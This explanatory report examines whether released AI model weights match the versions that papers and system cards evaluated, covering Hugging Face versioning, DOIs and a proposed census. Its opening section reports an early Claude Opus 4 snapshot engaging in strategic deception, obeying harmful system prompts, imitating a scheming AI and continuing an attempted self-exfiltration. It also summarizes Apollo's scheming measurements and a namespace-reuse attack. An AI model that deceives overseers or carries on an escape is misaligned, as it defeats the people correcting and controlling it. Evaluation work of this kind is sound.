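Companies often publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that the company tested many checkpoints, or "snapshots", during training. Some had gone through Anthropic's usual safety training. Others were "helpful-only" models, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic never meant to release the helpful-only models, but it tests them because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses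 to discuss them.

Some snapshots scored highest on tests related to biological and other weapons, while others did best on hacking or autonomous work. As a precaution, Anthropic included all the snapshots' scores in the report its leaders received before deciding how strictly to protect the models. They based the decision on the release candidates' capabilities and on trends during training. Results in the public document are from the final model unless otherwise noted.

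The alignment chapter often does specify otherwise. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

Anthropic's staff had also seen similar behavior. They attributed most of it to an excessive willingness to follow harmful system prompts. For example, when a system prompt told an early snapshot that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulated marketplace. While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training. In one set of tests, which included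 an app for selling sham medical products, early snapshots had complied almost every time, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

They also found that an early snapshot sometimes behaved as if it were the scheming AI from one of Anthropic's experiments. About 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in its training data. Extra training removed most of the problem.

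In some tests, Anthropic told the model that it had already copied itself off the company's servers without permission, and the model generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic added training against this only late in development, so the released version still largely behaved this way.

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that it had not obtained Apollo Research's results for the final model. It added that, judging by its own similar tests, the final model's behavior was roughly in line with that of other released models. Apollo then tested the released version with Anthropic's permission and published the comparison in June in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025).

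Apollo's tests give a model a task in an invented organization, where deceiving the people in charge would help it reach a goal. In the "strong nudge" condition, the prompt tells the model that nothing matters except the goal. In the other condition, the prompt only states the goal or, in one task, gives no goal.

| Condition | Tasks with less scheming in the released model | Tasks with more | Overall rate |
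|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | About half the early rate |

The rate without a nudge fell by half in the released model. This was where improvement mattered most, since ordinary prompts rarely tell a model to pursue one goal above everything else. But the rate was still higher than for any of the Claude Sonnet models, so Anthropic's estimate was somewhat optimistic.

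The strong-nudge result also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot had schemed mainly because it deferred too much to system prompts, fixing that fault should have reduced scheming most under the strongest prompts. One possible reason it didn't is that Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while Apollo's goals can be harmless, such as promoting renewable energy. The model may have learned to refuse the dark-web shopping task without learning much about staying honest while pursuing a good cause.

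Apollo said in June that it was still unsure whether its warning had been adequate or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what protections would surround the released model. Apollo had meant that Anthropic should investigate and do more safety training before release, which is close to what Anthropic did, but some readers took the warning as a judgment of the released model.

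### Why developers don't wait for the final version

Thorough testing takes time, and developers often continue training the model in the meantime. Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 1 and expects to finish safety training on May 25. An outside evaluator who needs three weeks has to start by May 11, using a snapshot of the model that will go through two more weeks of training. If the evaluator reports a serious fault on May 18, the company will try to fix it, and the better the fix works, the less accurately the report will describe the released model. To release the same version that was tested, the company would have to freeze the weights by May 11 or delay the release.

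Leaderboards have a similar delay, because Arena needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a score. Developers also tend to finish with several candidates that are good at different things, as Singh and colleagues note, and have to test them all to choose one. The strongest version may also be too slow or expensive to sell.

These pressures explain why developers test early versions, but not why a company would advertise the results as if they belonged to the released model. Most of the criticism is about that advertising, or about tests that nobody repeated on the released model.

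| Practice | Developers' reason | Critics' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a specially tuned version on a leaderboard | Companies try many custom versions, and outside developers can customize the public one | Nobody can use the model that earned the score |
| Testing many private versions | It shows which version people prefer | Publishing only the best score inflates it, and large companies do this the most |
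| Announcing scores from a preview | The company later optimizes the product for speed and everyday use | Customers can't get the model or the computing behind the scores |
| Giving outside evaluators an early snapshot | They can find faults while there is still time to fix them | Without a repeat test, nobody outside knows whether the fixes worked |

The developers' reason is strongest in the last row. Anthropic would have learned much less from Apollo if it had waited until the weights were final, and an early warning about deception is useful even if it soon goes out of date. The objection is also reasonable, because a glaring fault can hide subtler ones. While a snapshot obeys almost any system prompt, evaluators can't easily tell what else is wrong with it, so the fixed model needs to be tested again. Apollo published the results of a new test within about a month of the release. Anthropic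 could have asked for at least a shorter test before the release, though that might have delayed the launch.

Meta has a much weaker excuse. LMArena ranked the public Maverick within a week of its release, so Meta could have submitted those weights privately in March, when it had 27 other versions on the site, and published their score next to the 1417. Readers would have seen how much the extra tuning contributed to the second-place rank.

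## How do model hubs keep track of versions?

Nobody outside Meta can compare the files of the experimental Maverick with those of the public one, because Meta released only the public version's files. When a model's weights are on a hub such as Hugging Face, readers can usually find out which version they have and go back to an earlier one. Most scripts don't specify a version, though, so they load the owner's latest upload. The owner can also erase or hide earlier versions.

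### Commits and content hashes

Hugging Face keeps its repositories in git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Each commit records every file in the repository at that moment, along with a message, a date and the previous commit's hash. Git computes the new commit's 40-character hash from all of this. Changing one character in any file changes the hash, so in practice a commit hash can refer to only one set of files.

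Weights are too large to keep in git itself. Anyone who clones a git repository downloads every past version of every file, which for a model could mean gigabytes of old data, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*. The hub therefore stores large files separately and puts a small pointer file in the repository. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that the pointer contains the real file's size and its SHA-256 hash, a checksum computed from the file's contents. The commit hash depends on the pointer, which depends on the weights, so the commit hash identifies the weights even though git never stores them.

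Two files with different checksums may still hold the same weights. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows the history of a weight file that its owner uploaded in November 2022 and replaced in April 2024. Both versions are 440,449,768 bytes long, but their checksums differ. According to the commit message, the owner only renamed some blocks of weights.

However, commit messages can leave out a lot. In the commit *Update weights*, Rocketknight1, a Hugging Face employee, replaced a 3,531,008-byte file with a 453,864-byte file of the same name. The message mentions a fix to naming but doesn't explain why the file shrank to about an eighth of its size. Someone would have to load both files and compare them to learn whether the values changed.

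### What a script receives

A commit's 40-character identifier is awkward to type, so git lets owners name commits. A branch, such as "main", is a name that moves to each new commit an owner adds to it. A tag, such as "v1.0", is meant to stay on one commit. But Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* gives commands for creating and deleting tags, so an owner can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit.

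A script that gives only a repository's name gets the latest commit on main. To get another version, the script has to set the "revision" parameter to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* warns that the hash must be complete, so the seven-character short form that often appears in papers and on web pages won't work.

Suppose the team behind the fictional Heron-Med model makes three commits to its repository. One outside researcher loads the model by name alone. Another pins it to the full hash of the first commit, which starts with 7c41e0b.

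| Date | Commit | What the team changes | The unpinned script receives | The pinned script receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 7c41e0b | Uploads the evaluated model | Evaluated weights, default temperature 1.0 | Evaluated weights, default temperature 1.0 |
| April 10 | b20d95e | Lowers the default temperature to 0.7 | Evaluated weights, default temperature 0.7 | Evaluated weights, default temperature 1.0 |
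| June 2 | e8f3a17 | Replaces the weights with retrained ones | Retrained weights, default temperature 0.7 | Evaluated weights, default temperature 1.0 |

The April change affects the unpinned script only if the script doesn't set its own temperature. In June the weights change too. The file is still called model.safetensors and the script runs without an error, so the researcher may well attribute a lower misalignment rate to the judge or to chance.

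Pinning also keeps the tokenizer, the chat template and the model card at the same version, because they are in the same commit. It has no effect on the software, the hardware or any settings in the script. A pinned script doesn't pick up corrections. If the team retrained Heron-Med because of a serious fault, the second researcher won't find out unless they check the current model card.

A team that forgot to pin a revision can often recover the commit hash from its own computer. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the download software puts each revision in a folder named after its full commit hash, and a text file records which commit "main" referred to at the last download. Clearing the cache deletes these records.

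### Erased and hidden versions

An owner can compress a repository's entire history into a single commit, which Hugging Face calls a super-squash. Hugging Face suggests it to owners who want to reclaim storage from old versions, and warns that it permanently removes the commit history and the old large files. If the Heron-Med team squashed its repository in July, only the retrained weights would remain, under a new hash. The pinned script would fail, while the unpinned one would still run as before.

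Storing the weights a paper evaluated costs too little to justify deleting them. Hugging Face sells extra public storage to paying subscribers at $12 per terabyte per month for most amounts. At that rate, keeping Heron-Med's original 14 gigabytes would cost about 17 cents a month.

Owners can also delete a single large file without changing the commits. Downloads of that revision then fail, but the pointer still shows the missing file's size and checksum. If an outsider kept a copy of the weights, the pointer is enough to prove the copy is genuine.

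Many models disappear from view without being deleted. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that when an owner makes a repository private, other visitors get a "404 - Repo not found" error. They can't tell from this whether the model still exists. An owner can instead require users to request access, which involves sharing their username and email address before they can get the files. This is a reasonable precaution for a model organism trained to be harmful, but it makes replication depend on the owner's permission.

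Copies made by other people offer some protection against this. But when someone duplicates a public model with the hub's button, the copy's history is a single new commit, according to Hugging Face's *Next Steps*. The original and the copy then have different commit hashes even if every weight file is identical. Readers can compare them using the files' checksums instead.

### Abandoned names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, a stranger can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this.

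Scripts that load a deleted model stop working, so their users know something has happened. If a stranger later takes the model's name, the scripts start working again but load the stranger's files.

Transferring a model to another account is more dangerous. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so old scripts keep working. But if the owner then deletes the old account, a stranger can register it and upload a model under the old name. That model takes priority over the redirect, and old scripts load it without an error.

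Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing hidden code, which gave them access to the machines running the models once they deployed them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans for abandoned models every day and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

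For someone replicating a paper, this is unlikely to happen by accident, because a stranger would have to choose both the same account name and the same model name. The realistic worry is a deliberate attack. Pinning to a full commit hash prevents the substitution. The stranger's repository won't contain that commit unless it also contains the original files, so the script will fail instead of loading the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning. For sensitive work, they also advise keeping a copy in storage that the user controls, which is the only one of the two measures that helps if the original is gone.

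### What a DOI fixes

A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a permanent reference of the kind that journals assign to articles. Hugging Face has let owners generate DOIs for models since October 2022, as it announced in *Introducing DOI* (2022).

Once a model on Hugging Face has a DOI, its owner has to ask the site's support staff before deleting it, renaming it or changing who can see it. In the forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, a user called nioni, who had generated a DOI by mistake, reported writing to support twice without getting a reply. Another forum member confirmed that only staff could remove the DOI, and nioni eventually got help through Hugging Face's Discord chat.

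The lock doesn't stop an owner from uploading new weights. The owner can then generate a new DOI for the current revision, which makes the old one outdated, according to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, but the owner has to request it. If the Heron-Med team generated a DOI in March and didn't request another in June, the DOI would still belong to the evaluated revision, but a reader who found the repository through it and loaded the model by name would get the retrained weights. Squashing isn't among the actions Hugging Face lists as locked, either. A paper that cites a DOI should therefore also give the commit hash.

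DataCite, which registers these DOIs, has a looser rule. Its *Versioning* recommends a new DOI for major changes and allows the same DOI for minor ones, as long as the owner updates the description. Each owner decides which changes are major. In *DOI Generation*, ABC Center takes the stricter view that any change to a model on Hugging Face requires a new DOI. The stricter rule is better for weights because a reader can't know in advance which small change will affect a result.

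### Publishing many checkpoints

A paper may report results for dozens of models, and a study of training may need hundreds of checkpoints from one run. Owners can give each model or checkpoint its own repository or store several as revisions in one repository.

Giving each version its own repository is the easiest method to understand. The corrected TAR model has its own repository, and so does the early version of each Pythia model, such as EleutherAI's *pythia-1.4b-v0*. Each name refers to one model, and each model can have its own card. But the number of repositories can quickly become unmanageable. The nine extra seeds for each of five Pythia sizes make 45 training runs. With 154 checkpoints per run, giving every checkpoint its own repository would require 6,930 of them.

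*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to write code in less common programming languages. The models share one repository, nuprl's *agnostics*, where each is a revision tagged with its name in the paper. The main branch contains only a short README and a settings file, 1.84 kilobytes in all, so someone who forgets to choose a revision gets no weights and notices at once.

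This arrangement ties the names in the report directly to the files, which few repositories do. But the hub doesn't track the repository's downloads, and a visitor who opens it sees no weights and may assume the upload failed. The owner can also change or delete the tags, so other researchers should still record the commit hash behind the tag they used.

Each Pythia model has 154 training checkpoints, each on its own branch, and the last is for step 143,000, according to EleutherAI's *pythia 12b* model card. A script that sets the revision to "step50000" gets the weights from that step. The main branch holds the finished model, which exactly matches the last checkpoint's branch, according to the card for EleutherAI's *pythia-70m-v0*.

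| Arrangement | What a script gets if it doesn't set a revision | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| One repository per model | The latest version of that model | A few models that people will use separately |
| One tag per model (Agnostics) | No weights | All the models in one paper |
| One branch per training step (Pythia) | The finished model | Many checkpoints from one run |

Pythia's arrangement makes the finished model easy to load, but a researcher can also load it by mistake without noticing. Someone who means to study step 50,000 but leaves out the revision gets a working model that has trained for almost three times as long. Copying sample code without reading it can also load the wrong model. The card for EleutherAI's *pythia 410m seed8* includes code that loads pythia-70m-seed3, which has about a sixth as many weights and a different seed. The card's author evidently reused the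 text across the suite.

At 16 bits per weight, 154 checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight model would fill about 3.7 terabytes. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced storage buckets, a cheaper way to handle files that change often, and it recommends them for training checkpoints, among other uses. A bucket has no version history. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*, an owner can overwrite a file in place, and nobody can recover a deleted file.

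Buckets make sense for the thousands of intermediate files that nobody will cite. However, the training program can overwrite a checkpoint in a bucket after a team has evaluated it. Hugging Face intends buckets for work in progress and repositories for finished models, but a checkpoint behind a published result belongs in a repository even if training continues. Copying it there before the evaluation is the simplest way to avoid losing it.

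### Kaggle, Zenodo and Ollama

Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, numbers a model's versions 1, 2, 3 and so on. A script can specify a version number; otherwise it gets the latest version. Numbers are easier to read and cite than hashes. But Saraf and Balassiano found that Kaggle also lists thousands of models that come from Hugging Face, and a reader can't tell from a Kaggle version number which Hugging Face commit the files came from.

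Zenodo, an archive for research data run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives every version its own record and DOI. It also gives the work as a whole a concept DOI, which always leads to the latest version. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, recommends the concept DOI for citing a work in general. It would be the wrong choice for a paper's results because, like a main branch, it points to something different once a new version is added.

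Ollama, a program that runs models on personal computers, can group very different models under one short name. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also released several distilled models, much smaller models trained on the large one's answers. In Ollama, the command "ollama run deepseek-r1" starts a distilled model with 8 billion weights. To get the full model, users must add ":671b" and download 404 gigabytes. That is about 4.8 bits per weight, so even the full model is a quantized copy.

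A paper that reports running "deepseek-r1" in Ollama may therefore have tested a model with about one eighty-fourth as many weights as readers assume. Adding the size to the name doesn't fully identify the model. In 2025, Willison noticed that "deepseek-r1:8b" had switched within a week from a distilled model built on Meta's Llama to one built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Two researchers who typed the same command a few days apart could have gotten models built on different companies' base weights. Willison recommended a longer name, "deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0", which gives the release date, the base model and the type of quantization.

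### Semantic versioning for weights

Ollama describes this release as a "minor version upgrade". The phrase comes from software, where many projects use a convention called semantic versioning. A version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. Programmers raise the last part, the patch number, when they fix a bug. They raise the middle part, the minor number, when they add a feature without breaking programs that rely on the old version, and the first part, the major number, when a change may break those programs.

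Hugging Face has no official system for labeling model versions. Owners instead put version information in repository names, and Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 naming practices. One model's name ends in "v1", another's ends in "1.1", and many have no version number. Owners also often change the weights without changing the name. Ajibode and colleagues want hubs to move toward semantic versioning, along with clearer names and fuller documentation, so that users can judge whether it is safe to switch to a new release.

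Owners now choose their own version numbers, and a user who sees one go from 1 to 2 can't tell from it what has changed. Ajibode and colleagues compared releases whose names suggested a major version with those that suggested a minor one. The major releases averaged 31 changes and the minor ones 10. But when they sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of release, and concluded that owners may be choosing the numbers arbitrarily. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a comparison across nine categories can easily miss a real difference, and the averages do differ by a factor of three.

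Better discipline would help, but the software definitions don't transfer well to weights. A programmer can often test whether a change is breaking by running the programs that depend on the changed code. New weights with the same architecture load without error, so almost no retraining would count as a breaking change by that test. TAR-Bio-v2 fixed a fault in the training data and ran with the same code as v1, which in software would make it a patch, yet it was better than v1 at programming and much worse at basic biology. Converting a model to a new file format can stop older programs from loading it, which would count as a major change even though every weight keeps its value.

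Owners could define the levels by behavior and call a release major if its benchmark scores change by more than a fixed amount. But they would have to choose the benchmarks, and a change that doesn't matter to one user may ruin another's study. For example, this rule would make the retrained Pythia models a minor release, although they can't replace the old ones in every study.

A simpler rule would be to raise the major number when any weight changes, the minor number when the tokenizer, chat template or default settings change, and the patch number when only the documentation or file format changes. Heron-Med's three commits would then be versions 1.0.0, 1.1.0 and 2.0.0. Owners could apply the rule without running tests, and readers could tell from the major number whether two versions share the same weights. Readers would not know how much the behavior had changed, since correcting a chat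 template could change it more than a short round of extra training. They also could not be sure that the owner had followed the rule, so a paper that names version 1.0.0 would still need to include the full commit hash.

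## How often do public weights differ from the evaluated ones?

Nobody has published a census comparing the results in alignment papers with the released weights, so the share of papers with a mismatch is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from an audit of image classifiers, large counts of how owners name and update their models, and a few papers that document their own files unusually well.

### Rescoring released checkpoints

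The closest thing to a census covers machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Developers judge it by the model's accuracy on the removed data, the retained data, and a separate test set. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, looked for releases that report these accuracies for every checkpoint, so that an outsider can download a checkpoint and check its published numbers. They found only two, MU-Bench and Unlearning Comparator, and tested image classifiers from both.

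Shen and Li ran each checkpoint exactly as released and accepted it if its accuracies came within 2 percentage points of the published ones. In the main set from MU-Bench, 71 of 72 checkpoints passed. In Unlearning Comparator, 42 of 50 passed, and all eight failures came from one unlearning method, SalUn. In nearly every SalUn case they examined on the same image collection, only one of the three accuracies, the one on removed data, disagreed with the published value. They conclude that they and the developers had scored different images. If so, even these failures probably don't involve the wrong weights.

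These results are good, but they come from a favorable sample. The 72 MU-Bench checkpoints are the ones, out of 180, that met the benchmark's own standard for successful unlearning. Teams that publish a separate row for every checkpoint are probably also more careful than most. The 122 checkpoints in the two sets also come from only two releases. An upload script that picks the wrong files may do so for every model, so the sample size for estimating how often teams make such mistakes is closer to two than to 122. The paper also reports that 263 checkpoints reproduced their published numbers, but this isn't a success rate, because the audit excluded the ones that failed.

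Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are the evaluated ones, either. MU-Bench's published results typically vary by about 1.2 points between seeds, which is less than the 2 points the audit allowed, so a rerun uploaded by mistake could often have passed.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also provides a little evidence about settings. It tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For 7 of the papers, the released model card or configuration file gives a setting that differs from the one in the paper. Only 34 of the 100 papers came with public code, data and weights, so if all 7 are in that group, about one in five of its papers have a discrepancy. But the researchers favored papers that took few resources to reproduce, and they report the discrepancies while explaining why agents failed,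 so neither figure is an estimate for the whole conference.

In 38 of the 400 runs, an agent's main error was measuring the wrong artifact. This count doesn't measure how often public weights differ from the evaluated ones, because an agent can pick the wrong file even when the authors uploaded the right one.

### What the 40.87% figure counts

The largest relevant study, by Ajibode and colleagues, covers 52,227 language models on Hugging Face. Its results show that 40.87% of all file changes were to weight files (524,419 of 1,282,874). Its abstract instead describes 40.87% as the share of weight-file changes that appear in neither the model's name nor its documentation, which would make it a measure of silent replacement.

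To judge how many of those changes owners had declared, the paper compares them with the 3,471 models that have a version number in their names. The result is 0.66%, so by the paper's measure, owners left nearly all weight changes undeclared, not 41%. However, the calculation divides a number of models by a number of file changes, and it doesn't account for what owners wrote in their documentation.

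The total also seems to include first uploads. Files in the safetensors format account for about 328,000 of the weight changes, at an average of 7.88 per model, which implies roughly 41,700 models, or 80% of the sample. It's hard to believe that so many owners replaced their weights, so the total probably includes new files as changes. Because owners split large models into several files, a single upload may count several times.

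Even a perfect count of weight changes would not give the share of papers with a mismatch. Most repositories on the hub have no paper attached, and for those that do, the count can mislead in either direction. If the Heron-Med team had uploaded four checkpoints in a row and then evaluated the last, the repository would show three undeclared replacements even though the public model was the one evaluated. If the team had evaluated one run and then uploaded another, the public model would be the wrong one, but the repository would show a single upload and no later changes. The count would also miss the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta never released its weights.

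The study is better evidence about names. Only 6.64% of the models have a version number in their names. The 148 naming practices come from a sample of 384 names that the researchers sorted by hand, so the whole collection probably contains more. Ajibode and colleagues could not trace an unbroken sequence for 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones because some versions were missing, so someone whose paper names v2 may find only v3. Where they could compare successive versions, the weight files had changed in 67% of major releases and 48% of minor ones, so a new number often came with the old weights.

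Other labels on the hub are no more complete. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that owners had left the reuse method field, which records whether a model was made by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging others, empty for more than half of them. They trained a program to fill such gaps from configuration files and tags. It could help a census find unlabeled quantized copies, but it can't identify which copy a paper evaluated.

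### Code and weights on different sites

Researchers often keep their training code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face, and an update to one doesn't automatically reach the other. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, studied how closely activity on the two sites coincides. They selected models with at least 10,000 downloads and a GitHub repository that held training material, and grouped models that shared a repository into families. This left 904 models in 325 families. They divided each family's history into two-week periods and compared which periods had commits on each site.

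The most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, was "disperse" synchronization, in which activity on GitHub and Hugging Face overlapped for a while but much of it happened on one site alone. Hugging Face commits often continued after work on GitHub had stopped. On average, GitHub activity preceded the corresponding Hugging Face activity by 15.82 days.

These figures describe timing, and the researchers say they did not trace individual changes between GitHub and Hugging Face. In one of their examples, the owners of Magicoder, a code-writing model, changed its license and chat template on Hugging Face in March 2024 and updated a citation on GitHub that November. The paper presents this as a gap of nearly eight months, but the changes were unrelated, so there was nothing to synchronize. Equally, two commits on the same day could still leave the wrong weights in place.

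In a more worrying example, the GitHub repository for an Indonesian version of BERT received a training script, corrected model names and a change to the base model in the code in the summer of 2020, while nothing changed on Hugging Face for about three months. Anyone who used the new code to work out how the public weights were produced could have reached the wrong answer. The study shows that such gaps are common among popular models, but not how often the public weights differ from the ones a paper evaluated.

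### An earlier comparison of model collections

The worry that models with the same name can differ is older than most public chat models. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared 36 image classifier architectures that each appeared in at least two of four popular model collections. Of the 35 architectures with accuracy figures, 12 had a gap of more than 0.96 points between their highest and lowest reported accuracy, and the largest gap was 2.62 points.

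Such a gap can reverse a comparison between models. The Keras copy of ResNet V1 152 scored 76.6%, lower than the 77.37% scored by the Torchvision copy of ResNet V1 101, even though ResNet V1 152 is the larger network and should be slightly more accurate.

Most of these differences could come from separate training runs or different ways of preparing the images, but at least one seems to be a mislabeling. The ONNX collection listed SqueezeNet 1.1 as SqueezeNet 1.0, which Montes and colleagues noticed because the file needed less than half as much computation as Torchvision's 1.0 model. They compared the accuracies that the collections advertised and did not rerun the models, so 12 in 35 is the rate at which collections disagree with each other, not with the papers that introduced the models.

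### What ten releases record

A few recent papers state exactly how their released files relate to the models they tested. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) studies edits that improve a model but can also introduce another behavior. It provides its modified edit, REPAIR+M, as a patch. Applying the patch to an earlier published repair reproduces the evaluated checkpoint byte for byte.

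They also retested that earlier repair. Every edited block of weights matched the published hashes, and they used the original questions, prompts, sampling settings and grader. The unrepaired model scored 7.7% on a mathematics test, close to the published 7.9%, but the repaired model scored 3.5 points above its published result (confidence interval 1.6 to 5.3 points). Most of the gap came from three of the original evaluation's ten jobs, and they could not explain it. Someone who looked only at the scores might well have concluded that the public weights were the wrong ones.

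*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests whether a model's internal activity can reveal risky requests, lists the repositories and revisions of its five 16-bit chat models. The one labeled "Llama 3.1 8B" is an "abliterated" copy from an account other than Meta's, altered to stop it refusing requests. A reader going by the label alone would probably download Meta's own model. The paper also uses a four-bit model and gives its file hashes, but its authors could not verify that it was converted from the same revision as the 16-bit weights, so they don't attribute the differences between the two to quantization alone.

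Papers outside alignment describe other kinds of cases. *DUEL* (2026), a study of language models that fill in masked text, tested most of its models as downloaded but had to get some from their developers because they were not on a public hub. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) found that a medical benchmark differed from its description in its prompts, images, patient group and several other respects. Nobody had recorded exactly which versions of some models were run, and the paper withdraws all of the benchmark's claims about safety and clinical performance.

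| Release or tested model | What the paper records | Relation to the evaluated model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPAIR+M | The patch rebuilds the checkpoint byte for byte | Same | *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* |
| The earlier repair | Hashes match, but the score is 3.5 points higher | Same weights, unexplained score | *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* |
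| Five 16-bit chat models | Repository and revision of each | Same | *The Entanglement Wall* |
| Four-bit chat model | File hashes, but not the revision it came from | Same file, unverified origin | *The Entanglement Wall* |
| MU-Bench, main set | 71 of 72 checkpoints reproduce their scores | Probably the same | Shen and Li |
| Unlearning Comparator | 42 of 50 reproduce their scores | Probably the same for 42, unresolved for 8 | Shen and Li |
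| Public diffusion models | Tested without modification | Same | *DUEL* |
| Diffusion models trained on the LM1B dataset | Obtained from their developers | Evaluated models not on a public hub | *DUEL* |
| ConvMemory v2 | A later export with seed 7, from the same recipe | Rerun | Pan |
| Radiology benchmark | Some model identities lost | Cannot be determined | *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* |

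This is a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often public weights differ from the evaluated ones. Every paper was included because it discusses its files in detail. This excludes papers that don't mention whether their public weights are the evaluated ones, and a typical paper may well be one of those. Several entries also come from outside alignment research, and several of the matches are easy ones, in which researchers downloaded somebody else's public model and noted which version they had.

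### How a census would work

A census needs a list of papers that doesn't depend on whether anyone has complained about the models. It could list every alignment paper from certain conferences in one year that reports a result for a model its authors trained, then draw a random sample. One template is the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, who drew 1,000 papers from 3,414 at NeurIPS and had an AI classifier read each one and look for its code, data and weights. The classifier fully verified 687 papers. People then checked whether the files were available for every paper in a smaller pool, and the final 100 papers came from that pool.

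Of the 687 papers, 33% had released code, data and weights. If alignment papers are similar, a census would require screening about 300 papers to find 100 with public weights. The number screened could be somewhat lower, because papers that released weights without the data would also count.

Some papers will be hard to classify even at this stage. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on models for satellite images and similar data. It found that 93 had released weights, 26 explicitly stated that there were no released weights, and the other 33 had no trace of any. A census should report papers like those 33 separately, because some of their authors may have published weights that have since disappeared.

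For each paper, the coders should choose one main result before they look at the repository. Otherwise they could search a long paper until they found a number that didn't match, and papers with many models would have more chances to fail. They could then use codes like these:

| Code | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Same | A matching checksum, or confirmation from the authors that names the commit |
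| Revised | A notice or commit showing that the weights changed after the evaluation |
| Rerun | A statement that the public weights come from another training run |
| One of several | A published average over several runs, with only some of them public |
| Not stated | Public weights, but nothing that links them to the result |
| Cannot be determined | The authors no longer have the files or records |

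Two people should code each paper independently, so that the census can include how often they agree. They should record differences in settings separately from differences in weights, since the right weights can come with the wrong chat template.

Rescoring the models would help, but a score alone should never determine the code. The unexplained 3.5 points in the weight-repair study would produce a false mismatch, and MU-Bench's small variation between seeds could produce a false match. Salunkhe and colleagues had the same difficulty with 76 runs in which an agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number. They could not tell whether the agent had made an error or the result varied with the seed and hardware.

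The coders would therefore have to write to many of the authors. They would do better to ask which commit produced a particular number, and to request the checksum of the authors' own copy, than to ask whether the model is "the one from the paper", since authors may say yes to that without checking. They should also ask authors whose releases look correct. Asking only about suspicious releases would clear up false alarms but miss the mismatches that leave no trace.

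Suppose a census draws 100 papers at random and finds 12 mismatches. For an observed share p among n papers, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. Finding 48 mismatches in 400 papers would narrow it to between 9% and 16%.

Unsettled papers could add more uncertainty than the size of the sample does. The interval assumes that the coders settled all 100 papers. If they found 12 mismatches and 58 matches but could not settle the other 30, the sample could contain anywhere from 12 to 42 mismatches. Leaving out the unsettled papers would give 12 in 70, or 17%, but this assumes that mismatches are as common when authors don't reply as when they do. Authors who have lost track of their checkpoints may be less likely to reply and more likely to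 have uploaded the wrong one.

### Which mismatches become known

No one has systematically counted these mismatches, so we know only of those that authors disclosed or outsiders happened to find. The TAR team announced its retrained model, and LMArena's users were looking into Llama 4 within days. Pythia and the emergent misalignment models also get close attention because many researchers build on them. If a model has only a few dozen downloads, perhaps nobody has ever rerun its evaluation.

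An invented example shows how strongly this can distort the record. Suppose there are 1,000 releases, 50 of them famous, and 10% of each group is mismatched. That makes 5 mismatches among the famous models and 95 among the rest. If outsiders discover 4 of the 5 but only 2 of the 95, the public record will contain 6 of the 100 mismatches. Famous models will account for two-thirds of the recorded cases but only 5% of all mismatches.

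Some mismatches would be missed even by outsiders who looked hard for them. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, points out that publishing the weights, data and recipe doesn't normally let users verify that the recipe produced those weights, because the same training gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. Gensyn fixed the order of the calculations for its model so that anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. With most other releases, a checkpoint could look normal even if it came from a different run of the same recipe than the one evaluated.

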